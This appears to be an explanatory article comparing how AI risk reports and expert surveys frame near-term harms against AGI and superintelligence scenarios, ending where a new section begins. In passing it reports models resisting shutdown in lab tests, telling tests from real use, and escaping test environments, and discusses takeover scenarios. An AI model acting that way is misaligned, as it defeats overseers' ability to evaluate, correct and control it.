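# Near-term AI harms and AGI scenarios in risk assessment

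## What is meant by near-term harms and by AGI-centred scenarios?

Governments, research institutes and AI companies publish reports on the harm that artificial intelligence (AI) could do. These reports describe harms and often rank them, to help officials and executives decide where to direct money and attention. Some focus on near-term harms, which current AI, or AI expected within a few years, causes or could cause. Examples are lost jobs, fraud, a hospital system that stops working because its only cloud supplier has failed, and control of the best models by a few firms. Others focus on scenarios centred on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. In these scenarios, the decisive step is the arrival of AGI or something more capable, and the harm that follows can include human extinction.

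A risk report cannot cover every harm, and the possible harms differ in when they would occur, how severe they would be and how much is known about them. Victims of voice-cloning fraud can testify about it, for example, while human extinction has no precedent. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis to which over 100 experts contributed, says policymakers face an "evidence dilemma". Because AI improves quickly and evidence about its risks arrives slowly, early action may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Risk report writers face the same dilemma earlier, when they decide what to cover. The harms, period and capabilities they choose are the report's framing.

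### How a risk assessment works

Assessors usually list what could go wrong, estimate each risk's likelihood and severity, rank the risks, and recommend what to do about those at the top. Some don't complete every step. Bengio and colleagues, for example, make no policy recommendations, though they write so that institutions can act in proportion to the severity and likelihood of each risk.

Estimating likelihood is hard even for familiar machines. *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023) cites the inquiry into the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while the engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed put the risk at about 1 in 100. These figures differed by a factor of 1,000 within one agency whose staff knew the hardware in detail, and nobody has comparable knowledge of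 an AI system that does not exist yet.

Framing excludes some harms from an assessment before anyone estimates these numbers. If the authors set an assessment period of three years, they leave out a harm that would take ten years to develop, and nobody estimates its likelihood. They also leave out power cuts and supplier bankruptcies if they decide to cover only what highly capable models can do.

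### AGI, superintelligence, catastrophe

Defining AGI as a system that "matches people across most cognitive tasks" leaves open which people and which tasks. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes this objection to performance-based definitions in general. They don't specify a set of tests, a rule for combining the scores or a pass mark, so a company that claims to have built AGI can choose all three itself. The quoted definition also leaves open whether the system has to act on its own or only perform well when prompted.

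Some researchers have tried to define levels of general AI precisely. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) describes a scale that Morris and colleagues proposed in 2024. A "Competent" general system performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, an "Expert" one at the 90th and a "Virtuoso" at the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. Morris and colleagues placed the systems of around 2024 below all of these, at "Emerging". Other writers define AGI as something near the top of this scale. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects several definitions, including one by Suleyman and Bhaskar, who define AGI as the point at which an AI performs all human cognitive skills better than the smartest humans. Two forecasters who agree about how the technology will develop could therefore give dates for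 "AGI" that are many years apart.

Superintelligence is AI that clearly exceeds the best human performance across almost all important cognitive tasks. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's version, in which AI greatly exceeds people "in virtually all domains of interest". AGI as Suleyman and Bhaskar define it is nearly superintelligence. AGI at the "Competent" level of Morris and colleagues is far below it, and a good deal could go wrong while developers progress from one to the other.

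The terms for very large harms also vary in meaning. A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large harm, but the threshold varies between reports and may be stated in deaths, in money or in neither. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Bostrom's definition, as quoted in the BMJ's *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024), covers both. A pandemic that killed fifty million people would be catastrophic by almost any threshold, but it would not be existential, because humanity would recover.

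Many writers ignore the difference. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) found people on both sides of the debate using the terms interchangeably. Yoshua Bengio, who warns of such risks, appears to treat "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" as synonyms in one article. Aidan Gomez, who thinks the worry is exaggerated, does the same with "existential threats", "doomsday scenarios" and "long-term risks". Swoboda and colleagues would reserve "existential" for extinction, because most of the debate is about extinction. That definition is neat, but it excludes the permanent collapse of civilisation and inescapable dystopia, both of which the philosopher Toby Ord counts as existential.

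### Four questions inside one distinction

Researchers had been sorting AI issues into "near-term" and "long-term" for some years when Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) reviewed the definitions in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*. They found that the definitions used different criteria. Miles Brundage, for example, had defined near-term issues by date, as those that society is "grappling with today", and long-term issues by technology, as those that arise only or mostly once AI is much more advanced. An issue can meet both definitions, as job loss arguably does.

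Prunkl and Whittlestone distinguish four questions, each a matter of degree. The first, capabilities, is whether an issue comes from current AI or from far more advanced AI. The second, extremity, is whether one considers harms of every size or only very large ones. The third, certainty, is how well people understand the issue. The fourth, impacts, is whether one studies immediate effects or effects much further into the future, including those that begin now and last.

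The answers to the four questions do tend to go together. Prunkl and Whittlestone concede that someone looking for the largest harms usually has to accept speculative ones, and they suspect that this tension between extremity and certainty drives much of the divide between researchers. The mistake is to infer the other three answers from one. In their example, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni used evidence about timing to dispute a claim about extremity. He argued in 2016 against Bostrom's claim that superhuman AI could threaten humanity, citing a survey in which experts did not expect such AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument never depended on its coming soon.

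Four cases show how the questions come apart. The placings are rough, and the evidence could move several of them.

| Case | Capabilities | Extremity | Certainty | Impacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job loss from automation | Present AI for some tasks; close to AGI for nearly all jobs | From one office to a whole labour market | Task automation is familiar; economists disagree about total employment | Immediate for the worker; could last decades |
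| Chip shortage | Present AI | Large losses, then recovery | Mechanism familiar, timing unknown | Immediate; months or years |
| AI-aided pathogen | Present AI or somewhat better | Catastrophic; existential at the extreme | Some steps observed, the whole never | Could come soon; some effects permanent |
| AI takeover | AGI or superintelligence | Existential | Mostly argument, with partial observations | Date in dispute; permanent |

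The chip shortage is the clearest near-term harm of the four. Makers of cars and phones would lose output, as would any service that needs more computing power than it has. But the UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for a 2023 summit, describes computing power as a key input to better models, so a shortage would probably also slow progress towards AGI. An assessor whose main fear is AGI might therefore count the shortage as a partial benefit.

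"Job loss" can mean that AI replaces some translators or junior programmers, which doesn't require AGI, or that it replaces almost all paid work, which requires something very close to AGI. If a paper lists "labour market effects" among the nearer harms without saying which it means, readers can't judge how severe the harm is.

The risk of AI-assisted engineering of pathogens does not fit neatly into either cluster. Swoboda and colleagues describe two main routes by which AI might cause extinction. In one, people misuse AI or an accident happens, with engineered diseases as a leading example. In the other, AI systems pursue goals that conflict with human interests. The second route typically assumes AGI or superintelligence, but misuse requires neither. Swoboda and colleagues cite an experiment in which Urbina and colleagues used an AI system built to design medicines to generate thousands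 of potential chemical weapons, some of them possibly deadlier than known agents. The experiment produced only candidate molecules, and for chemical rather than biological weapons, so it is only partial evidence about engineered diseases. Bengio and colleagues add that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices seeking biological weapons, though this is much weaker than showing that they would. A harm that needs no AGI still counts as near-term, even if, like this one, it could be among the most severe.

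In a takeover scenario, AI systems act against human interests and people cannot regain control. The capability this requires sets it apart from near-term harms. In 2020 it was natural to add that takeover lay far in the future. By July 2025, Brookings was reporting an industry consensus that AGI would arrive by 2030 or sooner, though Brookings itself rejected that view. "Long-term" has become a poor name for the scenario because many developers, rightly or wrongly, expect AGI within a few years.

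Prunkl and Whittlestone were most interested in another gap, the long-run effects of AI that already exists. Algorithms in use today might entrench an inequality for generations, or change what people expect of privacy until the older norm is forgotten. Neither cluster covers such effects, and Prunkl and Whittlestone thought researchers had neglected them for that reason. They also wanted more work on the medium term, five to ten years out.

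Two assessors could answer these questions and fill in the table identically, yet rank its rows in opposite orders. One may think that the worst-off people alive today have the strongest claim, and the other that future generations count just as much.

### The dispute of 2023

The disagreement moved from academic papers into newspapers in the spring of 2023, starting with the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which has since gathered more than 31,000 signatures. The signatories called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They asked whether people should let machines flood the news with propaganda, "automate away all the jobs", or risk losing control of civilisation. These questions covered both nearer harms and AGI scenarios, although the one about jobs described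 an extreme version of job loss.

The letter's notes cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues about the harms of large language models. The four objected at once. They wrote in a reply published on 31 March by DAIR (2023), Gebru's research institute, that the letter addressed "none of the ongoing harms" of AI. They listed exploiting workers and taking data, spreading synthetic media, and concentrating power in a few hands. Margaret Mitchell, one of the four, told Reuters that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*).

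The claim that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms was too strong. The signatories had raised propaganda and asked for watermarks, audits and liability for harm, and the critics who wrote Stochastic Parrots welcomed the proposal on watermarks. But these critics were right that the letter offered nothing on exploited labour and the taking of data. Their deeper objection was to the letter's focus on "powerful digital minds". They wanted regulators to look at the companies that build and sell the systems, since those companies can be held accountable for what they do.

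A one-sentence statement released on 30 May 2023 held that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement mentions no other harm from AI, but its preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), refers to a "broad spectrum" of urgent risks, and the press release calls for action on damage that people already suffer. The next day, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) asked why anyone would single out extinction. It argued that a global priority should be urgent as well as important, and that if the executives thought their existing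 systems or the next ones might kill everyone, they should be shutting down their data centres.

In June, a *Nature* editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today" sided with the critics. Swoboda and colleagues find two complaints in it. The first is that talk of doom feeds a race between nations, which suits the companies and weakens calls for regulation. The second is that such talk lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion. Price and Connelly, who have both held senior posts at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, answered in July that people can worry about two things at once. They also thought the editors lacked the expertise to dismiss a danger that some of the field's leading scientists took seriously. Whether attention to AGI draws attention away from present harms is a question of fact, but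 both sides mostly asserted their answer in these exchanges.

Governments avoided choosing between near-term harms and AGI-centred scenarios, at least on paper. The United Kingdom convened a summit at Bletchley Park to find next steps for the safe development of frontier AI, roughly the most capable models of the day, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). On 1 November, 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They called bias, privacy, fairness, accountability and human rights "critically important" and affirmed the urgency of dealing with them. They also warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from misuse of frontier AI or failures to control it, with particular concern about cybersecurity and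 biotechnology, and called understanding and acting on these risks "especially urgent". The joint agenda at the end of the declaration focuses on frontier risk.

The declaration does not mention AGI, superintelligence or extinction. Its term "frontier" corresponds to neither of the two clusters, because it covers whatever matches or exceeds today's best models, whether or not AGI is near, and its scope changes as the technology advances. This let governments that disagreed about AGI sign one text. It also gave later authors a choice of passages to build on. Bengio and colleagues, whose series of reports grew out of the summit, quote the passage on the frontier to explain why their 2026 edition concentrates on "emerging risks", and they rely on other bodies, including a United Nations scientific panel, to cover the broader concerns.

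## How do scientific reports on AI risk decide what to cover?

Four bodies have published scientific assessments of AI risk since January 2025, and each lists a different set of harms. An international group of experts led by Yoshua Bengio produces the International AI Safety Report, which came out in January 2025 and again in February 2026. A United Nations (UN) panel published a preliminary report in July 2026. The Alan Turing Institute in Britain published its assessment in September, and a committee of the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in China, published one in November. The lists differ mostly because of decisions about scope, some of which governments made before the experts first met.

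### Mandates

The UN panel had the least freedom to choose what to cover. The General Assembly created it by resolution in 2025, and the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) sets out its terms. Each year, its forty experts, appointed for three years, summarise existing research on the "opportunities, risks and impacts" of AI. They must not prescribe policy or cover the military domain. They first met in March 2026 and wrote the preliminary report in about three months.

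They sorted their findings into seven domains:

- the science of AI and where it is heading
- uses in science, health, education and agriculture
- the economy
- security, systems and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
- culture, personal autonomy and child safety
- governance and reliability

The domain on uses is mostly about benefits, which follows from a mandate that puts opportunities before risks. The panel calls its analysis "balanced", which it defines as evaluating data "without undue bias towards optimism or pessimism". This rule applies to evaluating evidence after a topic has been chosen. It doesn't require equal space for benefits and risks, or for present and future harms, so a panel could follow it and still leave out many harms. The members say they concentrated on some of the most pressing opportunities and risks, but they give no criteria for what counts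 as pressing.

The panel's membership probably also affected what it covered. Its members come from all five of the UN's regional groups, and it gives a good deal of space to people whom AI serves badly. One of its examples is Tigrinya, which seven to nine million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. Machine translation into Tigrinya has turned a sentence about intravenous antibiotics into one about intravenous insecticides, a mistake that could kill a patient today, without AGI.

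Bengio's group had a looser brief. The countries at the Bletchley Park summit agreed to support a report on the science of advanced AI, and the British government, which supplied much of the staff, accepted that the scientists would be independent. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) covers only general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks, because this type had advanced especially fast and researchers had studied its risks less than those of other AI. The report therefore excludes a system built only to score loan applicants, even if it treats some of them unfairly.

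The China-based committee chose its own subject for the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026). The report defines frontier AI as models at the limit of current capability, together with the agents and robots that developers build on them. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a series of steps towards a goal with little supervision.) The report sets no threshold of computing power, so its scope changes as models improve.

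They also leave out military uses as outside their research focus, while acknowledging that these bring a range of risks and are an important part of AI safety. The resolution decided this for the UN panel. Neither edition of the International AI Safety Report has a chapter on the subject. Harm caused by a commander relying on a faulty targeting system would be near-term on any definition, but an official who wanted that risk assessed would have to look elsewhere.

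The line between military and non-military risks is awkward to draw in practice. The UN panel excludes chemical and biological weapons only where they concern the military, so its scope covers a terrorist who uses AI to design a pathogen but not a state weapons programme that does the same.

### From thirteen chapters to eight

Bengio's International AI Safety Report has thirteen chapters on particular risks in its 2025 edition and eight in its 2026 edition. The 2026 edition drops the chapters on bias, privacy, copyright, the environment, the global divide in AI research, and "market concentration and single points of failure". It adds a chapter on human autonomy, which covers topics such as dependence on AI companions. Fraud, manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, unreliable systems, loss of control and labour markets each still have a chapter, some under new titles.

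The report now covers "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI and leaves broader concerns to bodies such as the UN panel. In his foreword, Bengio says the change followed extensive consultation and argues that careful analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high.

Bengio and colleagues count risks that have already caused documented harm as "emerging", so their report still covers near-term harms. Their first risk chapter is about the use of AI for scams, blackmail and non-consensual sexual images. They also kept labour markets, although early evidence showed no effect on overall employment. Economists disagree about how large the effect will become as AI improves, so the topic fits a report on uncertain risks.

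The treatment of market concentration is harder to explain. The 2025 edition gave about five pages to it and to single points of failure, where the breakdown of one model or supplier affects everyone who depends on it. The 2026 edition states in a footnote that its scope is narrower and lists bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright as examples of what was dropped, but doesn't mention concentration. In one of its forewords, Ashwini Vaishnaw, the Indian minister for information technology, writes that the edition reviews impacts on "labour markets, human autonomy and concentration of power". It has chapters on the first two but none on concentration of power.

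The definition of emerging risks doesn't obviously exclude market concentration. Bengio and colleagues report that developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which is a large part of why so few firms work at the frontier. Companion apps seem to fit the definition less well, since a fairly modest model can keep a lonely person talking. The writers probably applied the definition loosely and also considered which topics other bodies would cover.

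If so, they were trusting a body that had not yet started work. The General Assembly appointed the UN panel's members in February 2026, the month the new edition appeared. Even so, by July the panel had covered bias, privacy, the environment and concentration, and had put concentration near the front of its report. It mentioned copyright only in passing, as one of several areas of law that may need to adapt. When each body leaves a topic to the others, someone has to check that one of them covers it.

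There are good reasons to narrow a report's scope. A report that covers everything will cover most topics thinly, and the 2025 edition's chapter on the environment alone ran to about eleven pages. Specialists on energy or privacy law can keep those fields up to date better than a general team can, whereas few others were assessing loss of control internationally. The drawback is that officials with little time may read only the best-known report and treat its contents page as a list of what matters, though Bengio and colleagues don't claim that it is one.

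### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues link their choice of subject to the evidence dilemma from section 1, the choice between acting too early and waiting too long. Researchers need time to find out how a new model affects workers, voters or criminals' abilities, and by then developers may well have replaced it with a better one.

The 2025 edition ran into this problem before it was published. Its writers finished on 5 December 2024, and before the January release OpenAI shared early test results for a new model, o3, which did much better than any earlier model on some of the hardest tests of programming and reasoning. On one test of abstract reasoning, it achieved a result that Bengio and others had until recently thought out of reach. Bengio added a note asking readers to bear in mind that AI had become more capable since the report was written.

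The UN panel also uses the dilemma but states it more strongly, saying that by the time the evidence exists, it might be too late to decide. That is true of only some harms. If a hiring tool turns out to discriminate, a regulator can ban it and a court can award the applicants at least partial compensation. But when a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), nobody can recall the copies that people have downloaded. Waiting for evidence is much riskier in the second case, so an assessor needs to know whether a harm is reversible as well as how well researchers understand it.

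Waiting may also fail to produce the evidence. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so testing could miss a dangerous ability. The UN panel adds that governments mostly see the test data that developers choose to share. This part of the dilemma results from arrangements that companies and governments made and could change. The panel calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable", and recommends monitoring models after release, reporting incidents and developing better tests.

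Bengio and colleagues focus on the frontier because the dilemma is "most acute where scientific understanding is thinnest". Choosing topics this way can exclude a harm because researchers understand it well, however many people it hurts. The topics that remain are the less understood ones, which are not necessarily the largest risks.

The rule doesn't single out the frontier either. The UN panel lists seven examples of areas where it cannot yet draw confident conclusions:

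- whether productivity gains on single tasks will add up across an economy
- what AI will do to labour markets
- how far AI helps terrorists and other non-state groups to use chemical or biological agents
- how much energy, water and minerals AI consumes over its whole life cycle
- the effects of the global supply chain for AI
- whether governance measures work
- how effects on individuals add up to effects on society

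Most items on the list concern harms that do not require AGI. Assessors who focus on these nearer harms to avoid speculating about the largest ones may still lack good evidence. The list omits loss of control, but hardly because the panel is confident about it, since it writes elsewhere that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking.

Evidence is also uneven between countries. Economic studies of AI concentrate on rich countries, large firms and formal employment, and the panel warns that policy based on them may not suit the places where two thirds of the world's workers live. A scientific report can only synthesise studies that someone has funded. If nobody has studied how AI affects street traders in Lagos, a panel will have little to write about them, and readers may wrongly assume there is little to worry about.

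### Eight harms compared

The table compares how the reports treat eight kinds of harm. "Chapter" means the harm has its own chapter or main section, or shares one with a closely related subject. "Part" means the writers discuss it under a broader heading, and "mention" means they refer to it briefly. The last column is based on a news story by the Indian broadcaster NDTV about the Turing Institute's report, so a dash there means only that the harm isn't in the story.

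| Harm | Bengio, 2025 | Bengio and colleagues, 2026 | United Nations, 2026 | World Internet Conference, 2026 | Turing Institute, 2026, in NDTV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Chapter | Chapter | Chapter | Part | – |
| Supply chains | Chapter | No chapter | Part | Mention | – |
| Concentration of capability | Chapter | Mention | Chapter | No chapter | – |
| Misuse | Chapter | Chapter | Chapter | Chapter | Covered |
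| Loss of control | Chapter | Chapter | Part | Part | Covered |
| Rights and bias | Chapter | Mention | Chapter | Mention | – |
| Environment | Chapter | Mention | Chapter | No chapter | – |
| Military use | No chapter | No chapter | Excluded | Excluded | – |

Misuse and loss of control appear in every column. The 2023 Bletchley Declaration also singled out these risks from frontier AI, so the reports may agree partly because they had a shared starting point. They differ most in how they cover supply chains and concentration. The 2025 edition covers both in one chapter, the UN panel's report has a section on the few firms and countries that can train frontier models, and the World Internet Conference report discusses supply chains mainly through the example of banks that rely on the same few technology suppliers.

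Chapter headings are a crude measure of concern about a risk. The UN panel gives loss of control no domain of its own but discusses it in its executive summary, its pages on agents and its security domain, so counting headings would underestimate how worried the members are.

### Catastrophe and superintelligence

All four bodies take catastrophe seriously, but they use different terms for it. The UN panel writes that the gap between rapidly improving capabilities and the means of managing them "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". It says this could happen if novices used advanced AI for attacks that once required expertise, or if people lost control of autonomous systems, some of which have broken safety instructions in laboratory tests to avoid being shut down. The panel gives no probability and no threshold for "catastrophic". It mentions AGI and superintelligence in passing, among the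 labels people have given AI over the years. Its argument is based on agents that companies are already building, so a reader can accept it without believing that AGI is near.

The World Internet Conference's report combines catastrophic and existential risks, which section 1 kept apart, into one category. It covers consequences that are widespread, hard to reverse and potentially a threat to humanity's long-term survival. The report is more direct about superintelligence than the UN panel, warning that nobody has rigorous scientific guarantees that it would stay controllable and that losing control could have existential consequences. Its definition of superintelligence includes systems that only match the best human performance, which some writers would call AGI.

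The reports differ in tone partly because they were published at different times. Bengio and colleagues used evidence from before December 2025 and judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for a loss of control, though they were improving in relevant areas. By November 2026, the World Internet Conference could cite incidents, disclosed that summer, in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic had got beyond the intended limits of test environments and affected real systems. These incidents fell far short of an AI takeover, but they provided evidence beyond theory and laboratory experiments.

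NDTV quotes a Turing Institute report of 23 September as finding a "realistic possibility" that superintelligent systems will emerge within five years. The report's title begins "Frontier AI poses credible near-term risks", so the institute counts superintelligence as near-term, while other writers treat it as the defining example of the long term. In the vocabulary of section 1, this is an AGI-centred scenario with an early date, and "near-term" refers only to timing.

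NDTV's story opens by attributing to the institute a realistic possibility that humans might lose control of superintelligent machines within five years, but in the sentence it goes on to quote, the realistic possibility is that such systems will exist. In the institute's account, real human control could disappear if AI systems devise strategies that institutions cannot properly evaluate and act faster than organisations can respond. Someone could accept the forecast and still hope that institutions would avoid this condition. NDTV also describes the institute as set up to manage AI developments in Britain, but it does research rather than regulation. CETaS and CLTR's *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk* (2023) describes it as the country's national institute for data science and AI.

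In the institute's account, people lose control by handing critical tasks to AI because it does them faster or scores better. At some point, keeping a human in charge means accepting slower decisions or worse measured results. A manager may still sign off on every decision, but the institute would not call her control meaningful unless she can assess the evidence, challenge the options and enforce an alternative. This process doesn't require an AI to rebel and could begin with ordinary software in a bank or ministry, so near-term harms and AGI scenarios are hard to separate here.

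Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that by 2030 AI progress will have slowed or stalled, continued at its present rate or accelerated dramatically. The Turing Institute's forecast of a "realistic possibility" of superintelligence by 2031 falls towards the fast end of that range. The reports differ in emphasis, since the Turing Institute leads with one possible future while Bengio and colleagues present several side by side.

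### Four kinds of response

The World Internet Conference report is the most explicit about which risks should come first. It sorts the effects of frontier AI into five areas: misuse and crime; damage to the reliability of public information; failures in critical systems such as hospitals, banks and power grids; slow effects on jobs, education and independent judgement; and catastrophic and existential risks. It calls the first three the most pressing because they have already done considerable harm. It gives the example of a fake video, circulated before Ireland's 2025 presidential election, in which the candidate Catherine Connolly appeared to withdraw.

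The ranking relies partly on the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's database of media reports, which holds about 2,700 records of AI incidents and hazards for 2024, about 4,600 for 2025, and more than 4,600 for the first eight months of 2026. The writers warn that more records needn't mean more incidents, since coverage and collection methods change. Such records are also a problematic way to compare different kinds of risk, because journalists report events, such as a deepfake fraud with a victim and a date. This leaves out harms like a graduate never getting an interview, as well as catastrophes that haven't happened. The writers partly make up for this by also using safety tests and expert judgement, but harms that occur as separate incidents are still more likely to be counted.

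When it comes to action, they drop the five areas and ask two questions about each situation. Urgency depends on how much harm is already occurring, how fast it spreads and how long people have to intervene. Potential consequences depend on how far the harm could reach, how long it would last and whether anyone could reverse it. The answers lead to four kinds of response:

- **Rapid response**, where a problem is urgent but each case is limited, as with most fraud. Platforms and institutions share reports, block similar attempts, and warn and help the people affected.
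- **Long-term monitoring**, where the consequences could be wide but build up slowly, as with effects on employment. Governments track different groups and occupations, and adjust training and support as they learn more.
- **Safeguards before deployment**, where a problem is urgent and the harm could be wide and hard to reverse. Developers test for dangerous capabilities, hire people to attack the system, and keep the means to take over, roll back or shut down. They may have to postpone the release.
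- **Routine management**, where a problem is neither urgent nor serious. Ordinary quality control and user feedback are enough, with a fresh look if use expands.

The most pressing risks therefore don't automatically get the strongest precautions. Fraud is more pressing today and needs to be contained quickly. Work that could lead to superintelligence has caused less documented harm, but the writers want developers and researchers to proceed cautiously until they have shown it is adequately safe. A government could do both at once because the two responses fall largely to different people. Police and payment platforms deal with fraud, and laboratories handle testing before release.

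A conventional assessment multiplies or at least compares likelihood and severity, but this scheme replaces likelihood with urgency. That is understandable, since its writers consider the likelihood of catastrophe uncertain, and a made-up number would not help. However, it means that any scenario with terrible consequences and a short window for action would qualify for safeguards before deployment, however improbable it was.

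Urgency itself combines considerations that can pull apart. Superintelligence has caused no harm so far, which makes it look less urgent. The time to intervene might be very short once it arrived, which makes it look more so. If an assessor gave more weight to the harm already done, it would move to long-term monitoring, alongside jobs. The writers set no thresholds and describe their placings as qualitative comparisons, so two careful people could use the scheme and disagree. (The World Economic Forum, by contrast, surveys experts each year and publishes a ranking.)

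For rapid containment, the first kind of response also relies on incident reporting systems that most governments lack. The same writers examined how prepared 24 countries were to govern frontier AI and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

### Sponsors and shared authors

Funders may influence what a report covers. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic body, supported the United Nations panel, whose members have promised not to take instructions from any government. Staff of Britain's AI Safety Institute, a government body renamed the AI Security Institute by the second edition, have helped run both editions of the International AI Safety Report alongside the Canadian research institute Mila. Between the editions, the report dropped its chapters on bias and privacy and kept those on cyberattacks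 and weapons. This is suggestive but weak evidence of influence. Bengio and colleagues state that the writing team had full discretion, and they give scientific reasons for the change, on which others had been consulted.

Large AI companies have a stake in how reports treat concentration of capability, so industry influence is the more obvious explanation when a report leaves the subject out. The World Internet Conference report has no section on it, and its contributors include Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent. The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report has no chapter on it either, but company reviewers alone can't explain that omission. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft were among the companies that reviewed the 2026 edition, and all four had also reviewed Bengio's 2025 edition, which included a chapter on the subject.

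The reports' writers overlap a good deal. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel with the journalist Maria Ressa. At least four other panel members have written for or advised the International AI Safety Report series: Hoda Heidari, Balaraman Ravindran, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir. Zeng Yi, who co-led the World Internet Conference report, was China's nominee to the advisory panel for the series' 2025 edition. The UN panel and the World Internet Conference report both cite the International AI Safety Report. Its warnings about loss of control therefore reach officials through several channels, but the repeated warnings are not independent findings.

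## Which AI risks do experts rank highest, and over what period?

The panels in section 2 mostly describe AI risks without ranking them, but several organisations have surveyed experts and published rankings. The results can look contradictory. In one survey, AI ranks 30th among 33 global risks over the next two years and 5th over the next ten. In another, specialists give most kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. Much of the difference comes from the survey questions, especially the period they covered and how they defined a catastrophe.

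### AI among 33 global risks

For *The Global Risks Report 2026*, the World Economic Forum surveyed over 1,300 people from business, universities, government and civil society in August and September 2025. Respondents scored the severity of 33 risks, including "adverse outcomes of AI technologies", from 1 (low) to 7 (high), once for the next two years and once for the next ten. The Forum then ranked the risks by their average scores. AI ranked 30th over two years, with an average of 3.50. Over ten years it averaged 5.28 and rose to 5th, the largest rise in rank of any risk, behind extreme weather, loss of biodiversity, critical changes to the Earth's systems, and misinformation.

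The Forum suggests two reasons for the low rank over two years. Respondents may see AI's harms as still fairly distant, or may treat them as part of more current risks, such as armed conflict and misinformation. The list makes it easy to count AI's harms under other risks. A fake video of a politician is both an adverse outcome of AI and misinformation, and the Forum's definition of unemployment includes jobs lost to automation. Respondents may have used the AI category only for the remaining harms. However, they used the same list for both periods, so overlap can't explain much of the jump from 30th to 5th. Respondents probably ranked AI higher over the longer period mainly because they expect its worst effects after 2028.

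| Risk in the Forum's list | Rank over two years | Rank over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation and disinformation | 2 | 4 |
| Cyber insecurity | 6 | 8 |
| Lack of economic opportunity or unemployment | 13 | 14 |
| Concentration of strategic resources and technologies | 15 | 11 |
| Disruption of a systemically important supply chain | 19 | 26 |
| Adverse outcomes of AI technologies | 30 | 5 |

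The period also affects how the nearer harms rank. Fragile supply chains look more important over two years and concentration over ten, though both categories cover much besides AI. Respondents expected the vast majority of the 33 risks to become more severe, so a risk can fall in the ranking even if its score rises.

One risk, economic confrontation between states (through tariffs and sanctions, for example), scored lower over ten years than over two, and fell from 1st place to 19th. This is odd, because the ten-year period includes the first two years. Some respondents presumably scored how bad things would be in 2036 rather than the total harm up to then. If they treated AI the same way, its 5th place is weak evidence of how much total harm they expect over the decade.

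The Forum also asked which single risk was most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026. AI came 8th, far above its place in the two-year ranking, even though the period was shorter. Only 4% of respondents, about fifty people, chose it, but 23 of the 33 risks got 2% or less. When each person picks one risk, a small group of very worried people can raise its rank a lot, whereas an average includes everyone who isn't worried. In a separate survey, the Forum asked over 11,000 business leaders to pick the five biggest threats to their own country over two years. AI was among the top five in 20 of the 116 economies and first in three of them.

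The Forum's chapter on AI mainly covers jobs, loss of purpose and military use. Its worst case for jobs is a lasting split in which owners and highly skilled workers grow richer while many others lose work or accept lower pay. The Forum then asks what would happen to people who had enough to live on but no role in society. It also considers military use, which the UN panel and the World Internet Conference excluded, and describes a scenario in which an automated warning system misreads a missile test and triggers a response from an adversary's AI before any leader can intervene.

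The Forum gives general intelligence one paragraph, mostly about how it would speed up job losses. It calls loss of control "the ultimate threat to societies" but gives it only two paragraphs, on a gradual shift of power to AI systems and on AI research that people no longer understand. Respondents who gave AI a high score may have been thinking of mass unemployment, an accidental war or an AI takeover. AI's 5th place is therefore not evidence for starting an assessment with either near-term harms or AGI.

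### Twenty-four kinds of AI risk

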